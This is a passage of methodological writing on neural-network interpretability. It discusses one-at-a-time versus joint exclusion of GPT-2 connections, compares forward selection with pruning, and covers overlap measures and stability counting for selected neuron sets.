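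One-at-a-time exclusion can mislead in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues identified three connections in GPT-2 that could do most of the naming task alone. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent, so both kinds of exclusion are worth reporting.

The search also has to restart after each exclusion, just as a pruned probe has to be retrained. When Chen and colleagues removed their first set of connections and ran the rest of the network unchanged, accuracy was 46 percent, even though the remaining connections included almost all of the second perfect set.

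A researcher who has the compute for forward selection can usually run pruning as well, since pruning tends to take far fewer fits. Both should use the same data, candidates, probe and penalty, so that a disagreement can't come from the probe, as it could with the Gaussian search. If the two sets differ but their scores are within the tolerance, the researcher has found two alternatives. If one score is clearly lower, the search that produced it missed a better set. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove that the set is the best or the only good one.

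Any reported overlap between the sets should come with the overlap expected by chance and, ideally, a measure of the information they share. One such measure uses linear regression to predict each neuron in one set from all the neurons in the other. In the 16-neuron example, the forward-selected set would predict all four of the filter's neurons almost perfectly, while the filter's set would predict only one of the forward-selected four. This would show that forward selection had captured the filter's signal and three others, which the overlap of 0.14 does not reveal.

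Some of the 2026 studies check stability by counting how often each neuron is selected across runs, but this can also hide redundancy. If each run selects one of two nearly identical neurons at random, each appears in about half of the runs. A cutoff of 60 or 80 percent then discards both, even though every run used the signal they share. Grouping interchangeable neurons before counting would avoid this.
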